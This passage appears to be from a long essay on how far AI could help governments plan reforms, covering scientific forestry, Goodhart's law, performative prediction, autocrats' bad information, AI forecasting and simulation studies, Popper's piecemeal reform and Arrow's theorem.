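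Reviewing Scott's book in the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright complains that Scott never makes clear whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The complaint is fair, because the estimated loss of 20 to 30 per cent compares later spruce with earlier spruce. If the first crop yielded 50 per cent more than the old forest (an invented figure), a later fall of 30 per cent would still leave production about 5 per cent above where it started, though timber figures omit what the peasants lost. Seabright's wider charge is that Scott discusses Soviet collectivisation and modern scientific agriculture as if they had failed in the same sense. Seabright also attributes almost all of the dramatic fall in infant mortality to modern hygiene and public health replacing folk practice, and those methods depend on the general, textbook knowledge that Scott distrusts.

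Scott's four conditions partly answer this, since a vaccination programme in a democracy meets perhaps one of them. But Seabright is right that the book gives no way to predict which simplifications will work. Anyone planning a reform has to simplify, so it would help to know which of the omitted facts will matter later. The foresters could have known that only by understanding soil ecology, which nobody did at the time.

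### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the late 1790s, the French government, the Directory, began to tax houses by the number of their doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a house's size by walking round it. Peasants responded by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible. The state could recover the lost revenue by charging more for each opening, but Scott reports that the effects on the rural population's health lasted for more than a century.

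Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* also applies to the window tax. The number of windows tracked the size of a house only while owners had no reason to change one without the other. The tax gave them one, and bricking up a window was cheaper than living in a smaller house. How badly a measure fails therefore depends on whether people find it easier to change the measure or the thing it stands for. AI could make some measures harder to fake. If a system estimated floor area from aerial photographs, bricking up windows would no longer lower the tax, although owners might then build upwards.

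The *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that a model fitted to past behaviour can wrongly predict the effects of a new policy, because people chose that behaviour under the old one. This can happen even when nobody is trying to fool anyone. For example, unemployment in several countries had tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that accepting 6 per cent inflation would permanently lower unemployment. But the relationship held partly because inflation took firms and workers by surprise. Once they expect 6 per cent, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. In the 1970s, several governments faced high inflation and high unemployment together.

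Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use these to predict how people would behave under new rules. A very capable AI could presumably do this far better than economists have. But the remedy assumes that something stays fixed, and the expectations behind a social norm don't, because they are what a reformer sets out to change.

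### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have formalized this problem so that it can be analyzed mathematically. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model on new data, those data include the effects of its earlier predictions.

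A small example shows what can happen next. Suppose that of every hundred borrowers of a certain kind, ten would default even if the bank expected no defaults and charged its lowest rate. Each default that the bank predicts adds b defaults through higher interest, so

defaults = 10 + b × predicted defaults.

The bank first predicts 10, then uses the observed result as its next prediction. The table also includes negative values of b, for cases where people do the opposite of what the forecast suggests, as when drivers avoid a road because of a traffic warning.

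| b | 1st prediction | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | settles at 20 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.3 | 131.9 | runs away |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | settles near 6.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | alternates for ever |

With b at 1.5, the formula passes a hundred by the fifth round, which in practice would mean that every borrower had defaulted.

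Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. In the example, a stable prediction p must equal the number of defaults that follows it, so p = 10 + bp, which gives p = 10/(1 − b). If b is 0.5, p is 20, so the bank predicts 20 defaults and gets 20. If b is 1.5, p is −20, which is impossible for a number of defaults, and retraining moves predictions away from it anyway.

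Their central theorem generalises this. Let ε (epsilon) be the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. For the loss function, which is the penalty for errors, β (beta) limits how fast the slope can change as the model or the data change, and γ (gamma) is the least the function curves. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and the gap to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. If ε reaches γ/β, Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never settles. With the usual squared-error penalty in the bank example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1, which matches the table.

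A stable prediction can still harm the people it concerns. When the bank forecasts 20 defaults, 20 borrowers default, but ten of them do so because of the forecast. An auditor who checked only the forecast's accuracy would miss this harm.

Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model, the one with the smallest error on the data that it helps to produce. "Optimal" here refers only to error, as a version of their coin-tossing example shows. In this version, two groups of pupils would have 60 and 40 per cent chances of passing an exam if the school forecast even odds for everyone. For every percentage point by which a forecast departs from 50, the true chance moves a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, which match the rates at which the pupils then pass. The optimal forecasts are about 66.7 and 33.3 per cent, although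 the pupils then pass at rates of about 63.3 and 36.7. These exaggerated forecasts have a slightly lower average squared error because they push the pupils' chances closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which makes their results easier to predict. The gap between the groups, 20 points under even forecasts, widens to 25 under the stable forecasts and almost 27 under the optimal ones. Training a system only for accuracy can therefore reward it for making people more predictable.

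Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under somewhat different conditions on the loss, stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly to the model. When reactions are stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for stable models find the one with the largest error instead of the smallest.

Better methods help with some of this. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such techniques, includes one that combines stability with protection for underrepresented groups. In the bank example, an intelligent forecaster could solve for b from the results of the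 first two rounds, go straight to the stable prediction of 20, and tell the bank that the bank itself had caused half of the defaults.

That shortcut works only if b stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data, but people who remember the first time may behave differently the second time. Their work also doesn't measure how strongly real people react. Their credit-scoring simulation starts from real loan data, but they assumed how borrowers would react.

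Some people also have good reason to prove a forecast wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so no stable model exists. Smugglers who can see which of two roads the police are watching will take the other, however much intelligence the police have. The police do best by spreading their patrols so that neither road is safe, which means giving up on a definite prediction.

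### Why rulers get bad information

In the examples so far, nobody falsified the figures, even when they changed their behaviour to suit them. But much of what a government knows comes from people who gain or lose by what they report. A farmer may understate a harvest to pay less tax, and an official may overstate it to win promotion.

Officials are most tempted to hide failures under a ruler who punishes bad news. Suppose an official loses c if he admits a failure, and loses d if he hides it and is discovered, which happens with probability q. Telling the truth is better for him only if q is greater than c/d. If the penalty for being caught in a lie is three times the penalty for admitting the failure, the chance of discovery has to exceed one third. If the ruler then doubles the penalty for admitting failure and leaves the penalty for lying unchanged, it has to exceed two thirds. During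 China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain from the villages based on those reports, and famine followed.

Each layer of an organisation distorts the information it passes up. If each of five layers passes on four-fifths of the bad news it receives, only about a third reaches the top. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus (2023) sees this pattern in Vladimir Putin's plans for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On his account, Putin planned largely alone and in secret, sidelined his policy and military advisers, and relied on his secret services to tell him who in Ukraine would collaborate and who would fight. Nobody had the power to contradict him, so informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what that person wanted to hear. Elkus also blames poor military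 planning and bad luck, and an outsider cannot know how much each factor contributed.

Elkus concludes that being intelligent does not make anyone better at getting what they want from other people. That goes too far, since Putin's trouble was isolation more than a lack of intelligence, and a cleverer ruler might have asked for independent reports. Elkus acknowledges that his objections do not decisively refute scenarios in which a superintelligence takes control. He makes a sounder, narrower argument that a ruler who relies on frightened subordinates gets unreliable information, and that better reasoning can only partly make up for it.

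AI surveillance could often let a ruler check physical facts without relying on subordinates. Satellite images of the fields could have contradicted the harvest reports of 1958, and nobody in the villages could have altered them. The ruler would still need analysts willing to give him the result, or a system that sent it to him directly.

Surveillance is much less reliable as a guide to what people think. Suppose that 40 per cent of citizens oppose a policy, and that three-quarters of them hide it in everything they write or say near a microphone. A system that reads their messages finds 10 per cent opposed. Increasing a random sample from 1,000 people to a million cuts the statistical margin of error from about two percentage points either way to less than a tenth of a point. The extra data make the ruler more confident in an estimate that is still 30 points too low. The more harshly the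 state treats the critics it detects, the more critics will hide their views.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warned that AI could reinforce an autocrat's mistaken beliefs, since its data come from a society shaped by his own censorship and propaganda. A capable system might detect some hidden opposition, perhaps from what people buy or whom they avoid. But to learn which signs indicate opposition, it needs cases in which the truth later came out, and these are scarce where admitting opposition is dangerous. People also learn to manipulate automated systems. Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trigger surge prices, and points out that people trying to deceive an AI would have AI tools of their own.

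These arguments rest on reasoning and a few historical cases, and they don't show that surveillance leaves every ruler worse informed. A government that tolerates criticism also learns from newspapers, courts, opposition parties and elections, and can check the output of its AI systems against them. The danger of false confidence is greatest for a ruler who has suppressed these sources and expects AI to replace them.

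### Whether machine learning escapes Scott's criticism

Scott wrote about officials who had maps, registers and a handful of categories, whereas machine learning can use thousands of features of each person at once. Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025) describe this change in *Artificial intelligence and the state* as a move from variables to patterns, from rules to associations and from surveys to sensors. They propose this description as a starting point for research into what governments do with AI, so we don't yet know how well it fits real ministries.

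The sociologist Marion Fourcade and the political scientist Henry Farrell agree that machine learning discards much less information than a traditional bureaucracy. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) gives the example of Netflix, which sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them as their choices change. Tanzania's officials instead tried to make people fit their categories. Systems like Netflix's can even pick up some tacit knowledge. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written after Scott's death, Farrell says that a large language model is neither a set of explicit rules nor the practical skill that Scott admired. He leaves open whether such models will ease the problems Scott described or make them worse.

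More features would have helped the German foresters only up to a point. Suppose they had recorded every insect, fungus and fallen branch and trained a modern machine-learning system to predict timber yields. Its data for the first eighty years would have shown pure spruce growing splendidly on cleared ground. It could not have learned about the losses in the second crop, which had not yet been grown. An AI with knowledge of soil biology might have warned them by reasoning from known causes, but we understand fewer of the causes at work in societies than in soils. The foresters would also have had to want the warning. They had asked for the greatest constant volume of wood, and a system that served that aim would not have counted the peasants' lost grazing as a harm. Farrell and Fourcade make a similar point about social media companies, whose algorithms maximise "engagement" because the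 companies chose that goal.

Another drawback of detailed categories is that people can't see them. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used race, sex and neighbourhood to decide who was creditworthy. In "redlining", they marked off poor, mainly Black districts on maps, and anyone who looked at a map could see what they were doing and organise against it. After the law forbade this kind of discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, and later to machine learning that uses signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that people can deliberately respond to a classification only if they know about it. These systems still react to people, automatically reclassifying them according to what they do next.

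A government can protect its measures from Goodhart's law by hiding the categories it uses, but only until people discover them. People won't brick up their windows to change a count they don't know about. But borrowers who learned that a full battery helped their credit score would keep their phones charged, and their loans would be no safer. Secrecy also deprives the government of complaints it needs to find mistakes. A family refused a loan because of its street can point out that many of its neighbors pay their debts, and the lender can check. But when the refusal is based on a pattern across thousands of features, the family may not know what to dispute, so a mistake in the model can go on harming people without anyone being able to point it out.

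## Predicting and testing a reform

A forecast of a reform's effects compares the future with the reform to the future without it, and at most one of them will happen. Forecasters have to estimate the other by reasoning about causes, looking at similar cases, or running a trial in which only some people get the reform. AI has become much better at forecasting since 2024. How much that helps depends on what is being forecast. The average effect of a policy on thousands of people can be far easier to predict than one person's life or one political event.

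### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that tested how well data could predict the lives of individual families. The data came from a study that had followed several thousand American children from their birth around 2000. Competitors received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday. They also learned what had happened to half of the families by the time the child was fifteen, and then predicted six outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

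The 160 teams used many kinds of machine learning, and none predicted well. The usual measure of accuracy, R², is the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everybody, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means no errors. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth. A simple model that used four facts about each family did almost as well. The errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so a better technique applied to the same data probably wouldn't have helped much.

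Despite these results, it may still be possible to predict what a reform will do. A council can know that help with the rent would reduce evictions without knowing which families will face eviction. It also needs to know how large the reduction would be, and AI has a better record on that kind of question.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the language model GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, some people read a message or story that others don't, and then everybody answers the same questions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without the message, and took the difference as its forecast. The forecasts had a correlation of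 0.85 with the real effects, which was as good as or better than human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended, so GPT-4 can't have been repeating those results from its training data.

A high correlation shows that the model put the effects in roughly the right order, but the sizes could still be wrong. A forecaster who predicts gains of 4, 8 and 12 points when the real gains are 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation but doubles every effect. The *Nature* version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. GPT-4 also did less well on 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though pooled expert forecasts were no better there. A government mainly needs the order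 to choose between two leaflets, but it needs the size of the effect to decide whether a leaflet is worth printing.

Eva Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) comes closer to actual reforms. Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for numerical forecasts. She used only studies whose results first became public after the models' training data ended. To compare different outcomes, she measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 marks.

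The table gives her typical error (root mean squared error) for the 21 papers that came out from May 2026 onwards.

| Method of forecasting | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.200 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.187 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.146 |

The best model's typical error was almost three-quarters of the typical effect size, which the first row also gives. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could correct for it, the typical error fell to 0.120, against 0.196 for always predicting no effect. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result, and a few papers with surprising findings account for much of the average error. The models also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the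 six models, it did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how wrong the forecast was likely to be.

Astra is much more capable than Opus 4.6 but hardly more accurate here. That could mean the models are already near the limit of what can be predicted from a trial's written plan, though 21 papers are too few to tell. Vivalt could use only about a tenth of her original questions because the rest had no matching result or failed her checks. The trials were also limited to those researchers had been able to arrange, which leaves out changes such as a new constitution. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a survey of earlier work, also reports blind spots in forecasts of field experiments that involve gender, ethnicity or norms, and many reformers want to change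 norms.

### Simulating a population

A director could test a reform on a simulated copy of the population instead of asking a model to predict its effect. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions as that person. It matched people's answers on a standard survey of social attitudes about 69 per cent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as they were. The simulated population also reproduced the results of four out of five experiments, the same four that the real participants reproduced.

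Later tests have been less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people with their "digital twins" across 19 new studies and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's answers and the twin's.

Even a simulation that gives realistic answers can be a poor guide to what a policy would change. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a carbon tax from 40 to 42 per cent. A simulation that produces 40 and 50 per cent is close on both figures but makes the effect five times too large, while one that produces 60 and 62 per cent gets the effect right despite being 20 points too high on both. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found this problem when it used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour.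 The simulated answers were about as realistic as the predictions of ordinary regression models fitted to human data, but the language models missed the true effects by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 or less for the regressions.

Making the simulation more realistic could make its predictions less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. In one case, the error in the effect on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones, and 0.75 when Li and Ji told the model to reason from a theory of how values lead to action. A director who relied on such a simulation could easily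 mistake a change of opinion for a change in behaviour, especially in a society like Bicchieri's, where people condemn bribery but keep paying bribes.

Li and Ji used small models that were already dated by 2026, and more capable ones may do better. Training on the results of past experiments also helps. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had never seen, its predicted distribution of answers was 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers than before the training. This result measures how realistic the answers are, and a separate test is needed to show whether the model also estimates effects more accurately.

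### AI and the best human forecasters

Many of a director's questions concern single events, such as whether a coalition will hold until a bill passes. Researchers call people with an exceptional record on such questions *superforecasters*. A common measure of these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that then occurs scores 0.09. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that the best language model scored 0.101 on a benchmark called ForecastBench, while superforecasters scored 0.081.

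By July 2026, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

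Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. For some questions, the benchmark also shows entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and an AI can score well by copying that price. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market price. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of Metaculus's professionals outscored a team of the best bots in four quarterly comparisons, but the latest was from the second quarter of 2025. Telling the Future's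 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens the recent tournament successes to exhibition matches.

On this evidence, the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The difference in price and speed may matter more to a director. According to the Hindustan Times report, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry could afford to request forecasts for hundreds of versions of a bill. Mantic, another AI forecasting company, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

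A ministry would want to know what will happen *if* it acts, though, which is a harder kind of question and usually has no market price to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions in 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Cities often hire more police because crime is rising, so "if the city hires more police, crime will probably rise" may be true even when the extra police reduce crime. To isolate the effect of a policy, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed. The Institute plans to test whether AI can do this in the strategy game Freeciv where, unlike in a real country, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

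### What more data cannot remove

Some predictions fail because facts are missing. After the Fragile Families Challenge, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the models had failed. One reason was that the teams had data on too few families to learn the patterns, a problem that a larger study would reduce. The models also lacked facts that nobody had recorded and events that happened after the child turned nine. An AI with access to phones, bank accounts and medical records would have many of the unrecorded facts, but it would still have no record of events that had not yet happened, such as a future accident.

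Sensitivity to small differences is harder to overcome. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because tiny errors in the initial measurements grow. If errors double every two days (an illustrative figure), measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A second thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. More computing power helps with the calculation but does not correct errors in the measurements.

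Some social outcomes are hard to predict even with a lot of data. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists randomness, delays, network effects and extreme events as reasons why machine learning struggles to predict and control complex systems. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated the problem with an online music market of 48 songs by unknown bands. They randomly assigned visitors to one of eight separate copies of the market, where people could see how often earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded each song. One song that ranked 26th among listeners who couldn't see download counts came first in one copy and 40th in another. Every copy had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so no amount of data about either would have predicted which copy made the song a hit. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that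 a protest can likewise spread or die out depending on how many others a single person needs to see protesting before joining.

However, the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. A song's popularity also varied much less between groups when people couldn't see the download counts. A director can therefore sometimes make a result more predictable by changing the procedure, for example by having people vote at the same time instead of one after another. This option isn't available when a reform depends on an event that is nearly tied, such as the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida out of almost six million. Anybody forecasting American tax policy for 2001 had to guess the winner.

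### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that logic rules out predicting the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that predicting a future discovery in detail would mean having already made it, so "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." An official planning for nuclear weapons in 1935 would have needed to know about nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938. Popper was arguing against the claim that history has laws from which its future course can be worked out. He did not object to predicting what a tax would do under stated conditions.

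Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. But his argument does not rule out a superintelligence predicting what others will discover. A chemistry teacher can predict what pupils will find in tomorrow's practical because the teacher already knows the answer. In the same way, a system far ahead of human science could foresee much of what human scientists were about to discover.

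The exception is of limited use to a director, who wants to use the system to change society. Once people act on the system's discoveries, the course of events depends on its next discoveries, which it cannot predict. Rivals with comparable systems make prediction harder. A system ten times as fast as a rival's could in principle work through a year of the rival's reasoning in about five weeks, but it would still lack the results of experiments that neither system had run.

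Forecasts can also be useful without knowing future discoveries. Someone can predict that batteries will get cheaper without knowing how, and a change in the pension age will affect next year's retirements whatever physicists find. Popper's argument applies mostly to plans that run for decades, and advanced AI would probably make it apply sooner, because discoveries would come faster. AI research provides a little evidence for this, since Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, although they do well in other fields. Some experts regard this as a single run of correlated mistakes, which is possible, since the sample covers only one field over a few years.

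### The case for piecemeal reform

Popper's practical advice followed from his view that even the best theories may be wrong. In *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, the philosopher Shearmur (2023) explains that Popper held that actions have unintended consequences, so decision-makers need to hear when something has gone wrong. Popper therefore recommended *piecemeal reform*, meaning small changes whose effects people can observe and undo. His examples include a new kind of insurance and a new tax. A reformer who works this way compares the expected result of each change with the actual one and looks for effects that nobody wanted.

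A government that redesigns everything at once cannot make that comparison. If it changes the courts, schools, tax system and land ownership in the same year and crime rises, the cause could be any of these changes, a combination of them, or something unrelated. With ten possible changes, a government could choose among 1,024 combinations, but it would observe the result of only one.

Modern experimental methods weaken this argument where a country has many districts. A government could make ten changes in the same year, randomly choose the districts for each one separately, and still estimate the average effect of each change. AI could help design and track such a programme, so reformers could learn from bolder programmes than Popper had in mind. The method does not work for a currency, a constitution or an electoral system, because a country has only one of each.

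Some changes cannot be made gradually. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967, because switching only some drivers first would have caused collisions. Reforms whose parts work only together can also look like failures when a government tests the parts one at a time. In such cases governments have to rely more on forecasts, and good AI forecasts would be most useful.

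Popper also had a political reason for preferring small steps. A wholesale redesign takes many years and harms many people, so its leaders are tempted to silence complaints, and then they don't hear about their mistakes. AI would not remove that temptation. Shearmur, who admires Popper, thinks he paid too little attention to the institutions that would carry citizens' criticism to the government. Shearmur also argues that trial and error should not be an excuse to ignore the best current theories about what is possible. For example, demographic trends may make a pension promise unaffordable whatever voters think of it, and if that is already known, a trial would only waste time.

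### When a tested reform goes national

A successful trial shows that a reform worked for certain people, in certain places, when a certain organisation carried it out. All of these can change when a government extends the reform to everyone.

Published trials tend to exaggerate effects. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges (small changes to letters, forms and reminders) in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered more than 23 million people. The paper attributes about 70 per cent of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples. An AI that learns about reform from published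 papers learns from these exaggerated results, which may be one reason GPT-4 overestimated effects. The remedy is to train and test it on every trial, including those that found no effect.

The organisation in charge can matter as much as the policy. Trials in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, and the government decided to do this across the country. Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, ran a trial within the national programme. An international charity hired the teachers in some schools and the government hired them in others, on identical contracts. Test scores rose significantly where the charity did the hiring but did not rise at all where the government did. Differences between the teachers explained little of this. Bold and colleagues point to delays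 and to political and bureaucratic opposition, which also affected how people understood the contracts. AI might have got the wages paid on time, but it would not have won over the scheme's opponents. A forecaster who had read only the earlier trials would have had no reason to expect the government's version to fail.

Officials may also choose trial sites where a policy is likely to do well. *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), by the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang, examined more than 600 policy trials since 1980. Over 80 per cent of them took place in areas richer than the rest of the country. Local politicians who hoped for promotion also put extra money and effort into the trials, which other places could not match when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem, and its national policies suffered. Choosing the sites by lottery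 would fix the first problem without any AI, but politicians would still have good reason to try harder than usual when they knew their superiors were watching. AI could track how much each site spent, though the people it was measuring would want their figures to look good.

Even a fair trial with a clear result may not lead to any change. DellaVigna, Linos and Woojin Kim followed 73 nudge trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities later adopted a tested nudge in only 27 per cent of cases. Stronger evidence did little to raise the chance of adoption.

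### What AI can speed up

AI can already do much of the office work of a trial, such as drafting the plan, writing versions of a leaflet, checking records and analysing results. It can also help a government decide what to test. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where AI forecasts are most uncertain and where an answer could change a decision. If a model predicts with high confidence that forty versions of a tax letter will perform alike, a tax office can test two and spend the rest of its budget on something else.

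Trials may also need fewer people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) regards replacing human participants with simulated ones as unreliable and studies how to combine the two. Real participants still go through the trial, and researchers use a model's prediction of each person's result to remove some of the variation that has nothing to do with the reform. In a standard version of this method, if the correlation between predictions and results is ρ, the number of participants needed falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter, while 0.2, roughly what the digital twins achieved, cuts it by 4 per cent. Bad predictions do not reduce the number of participants needed, but they do not bias the result.

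Faster analysis doesn't shorten the wait for a reform's effects to appear. Suppose a government needs five rounds to get a reform right, and each round takes one year of design and analysis and three years for the effects to appear. The whole process takes 20 years. An AI that did all the design and analysis instantly would reduce it to 15. Testing several versions side by side could save more time by cutting the number of rounds.

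Getting permission can also take time. In one of Luuk's simulations with quick tests, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When a tenth of the steps needed someone else's authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. An ethics committee or a parliament could similarly slow a programme of social trials, though some of the delay would protect the participants.

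Researchers can partly avoid the wait for a reform's long-run effects by predicting them from early signs. For example, they might use past data to predict a training scheme's effects after nine years from the rise in employment in its first 18 months. AI could find better early signs than people have. But the method assumes that the reform affects the long-run outcome only through the signs that researchers measure. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment of the 1990s, gave poor families vouchers to move to less poor districts. Early studies found little improvement in the children's test scores, and a forecast based on those scores would have missed most of the later gain in earnings. In 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who had moved before the age of thirteen were earning 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose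 families had not received the vouchers.

A government that began the same experiment now would not have comparable results until the 2040s. By then AI may have changed what employers pay for and which districts are worth moving to, so those results might no longer apply to the families waiting for vouchers.

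## Finding aims that people can agree on

A director can use forecasts and trials to learn what a reform would do, but somebody still has to decide whether that result is worth having. A government can do what the public wants only if the public has a collective preference, and even a small group of sensible people may not have one.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a flood wall, and its three voters rank them as follows.

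| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | clinic | school | flood wall |
| Ben | school | flood wall | clinic |
| Carla | flood wall | clinic | school |

Anna and Carla prefer the clinic to the school, Anna and Ben prefer the school to the flood wall, and Ben and Carla prefer the flood wall to the clinic. Whatever the town builds, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the voting order chooses the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority preferences in 1785. They need not be common. If people ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear about 6 per cent of the time with three voters and about 9 per cent of the time in a large electorate.

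In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids this difficulty entirely. He considered rules that combine everybody's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule had to work for any set of individual rankings, and the group ranking could never be circular. If everybody preferred the clinic to the school, the group had to prefer it too. The group's ranking of the clinic and the school also had to depend only on how people ranked those two, not on what they thought of the flood wall. *Arrow's theorem* states that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one particular person's preferences.

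Greater intelligence does not remove the problem, because the theorem limits which rules can exist and assumes that whoever applies the rule knows everyone's ranking. Even if a superintelligence could read the three voters' minds, two of them would still prefer another option to whichever one it chose. But a designer can choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

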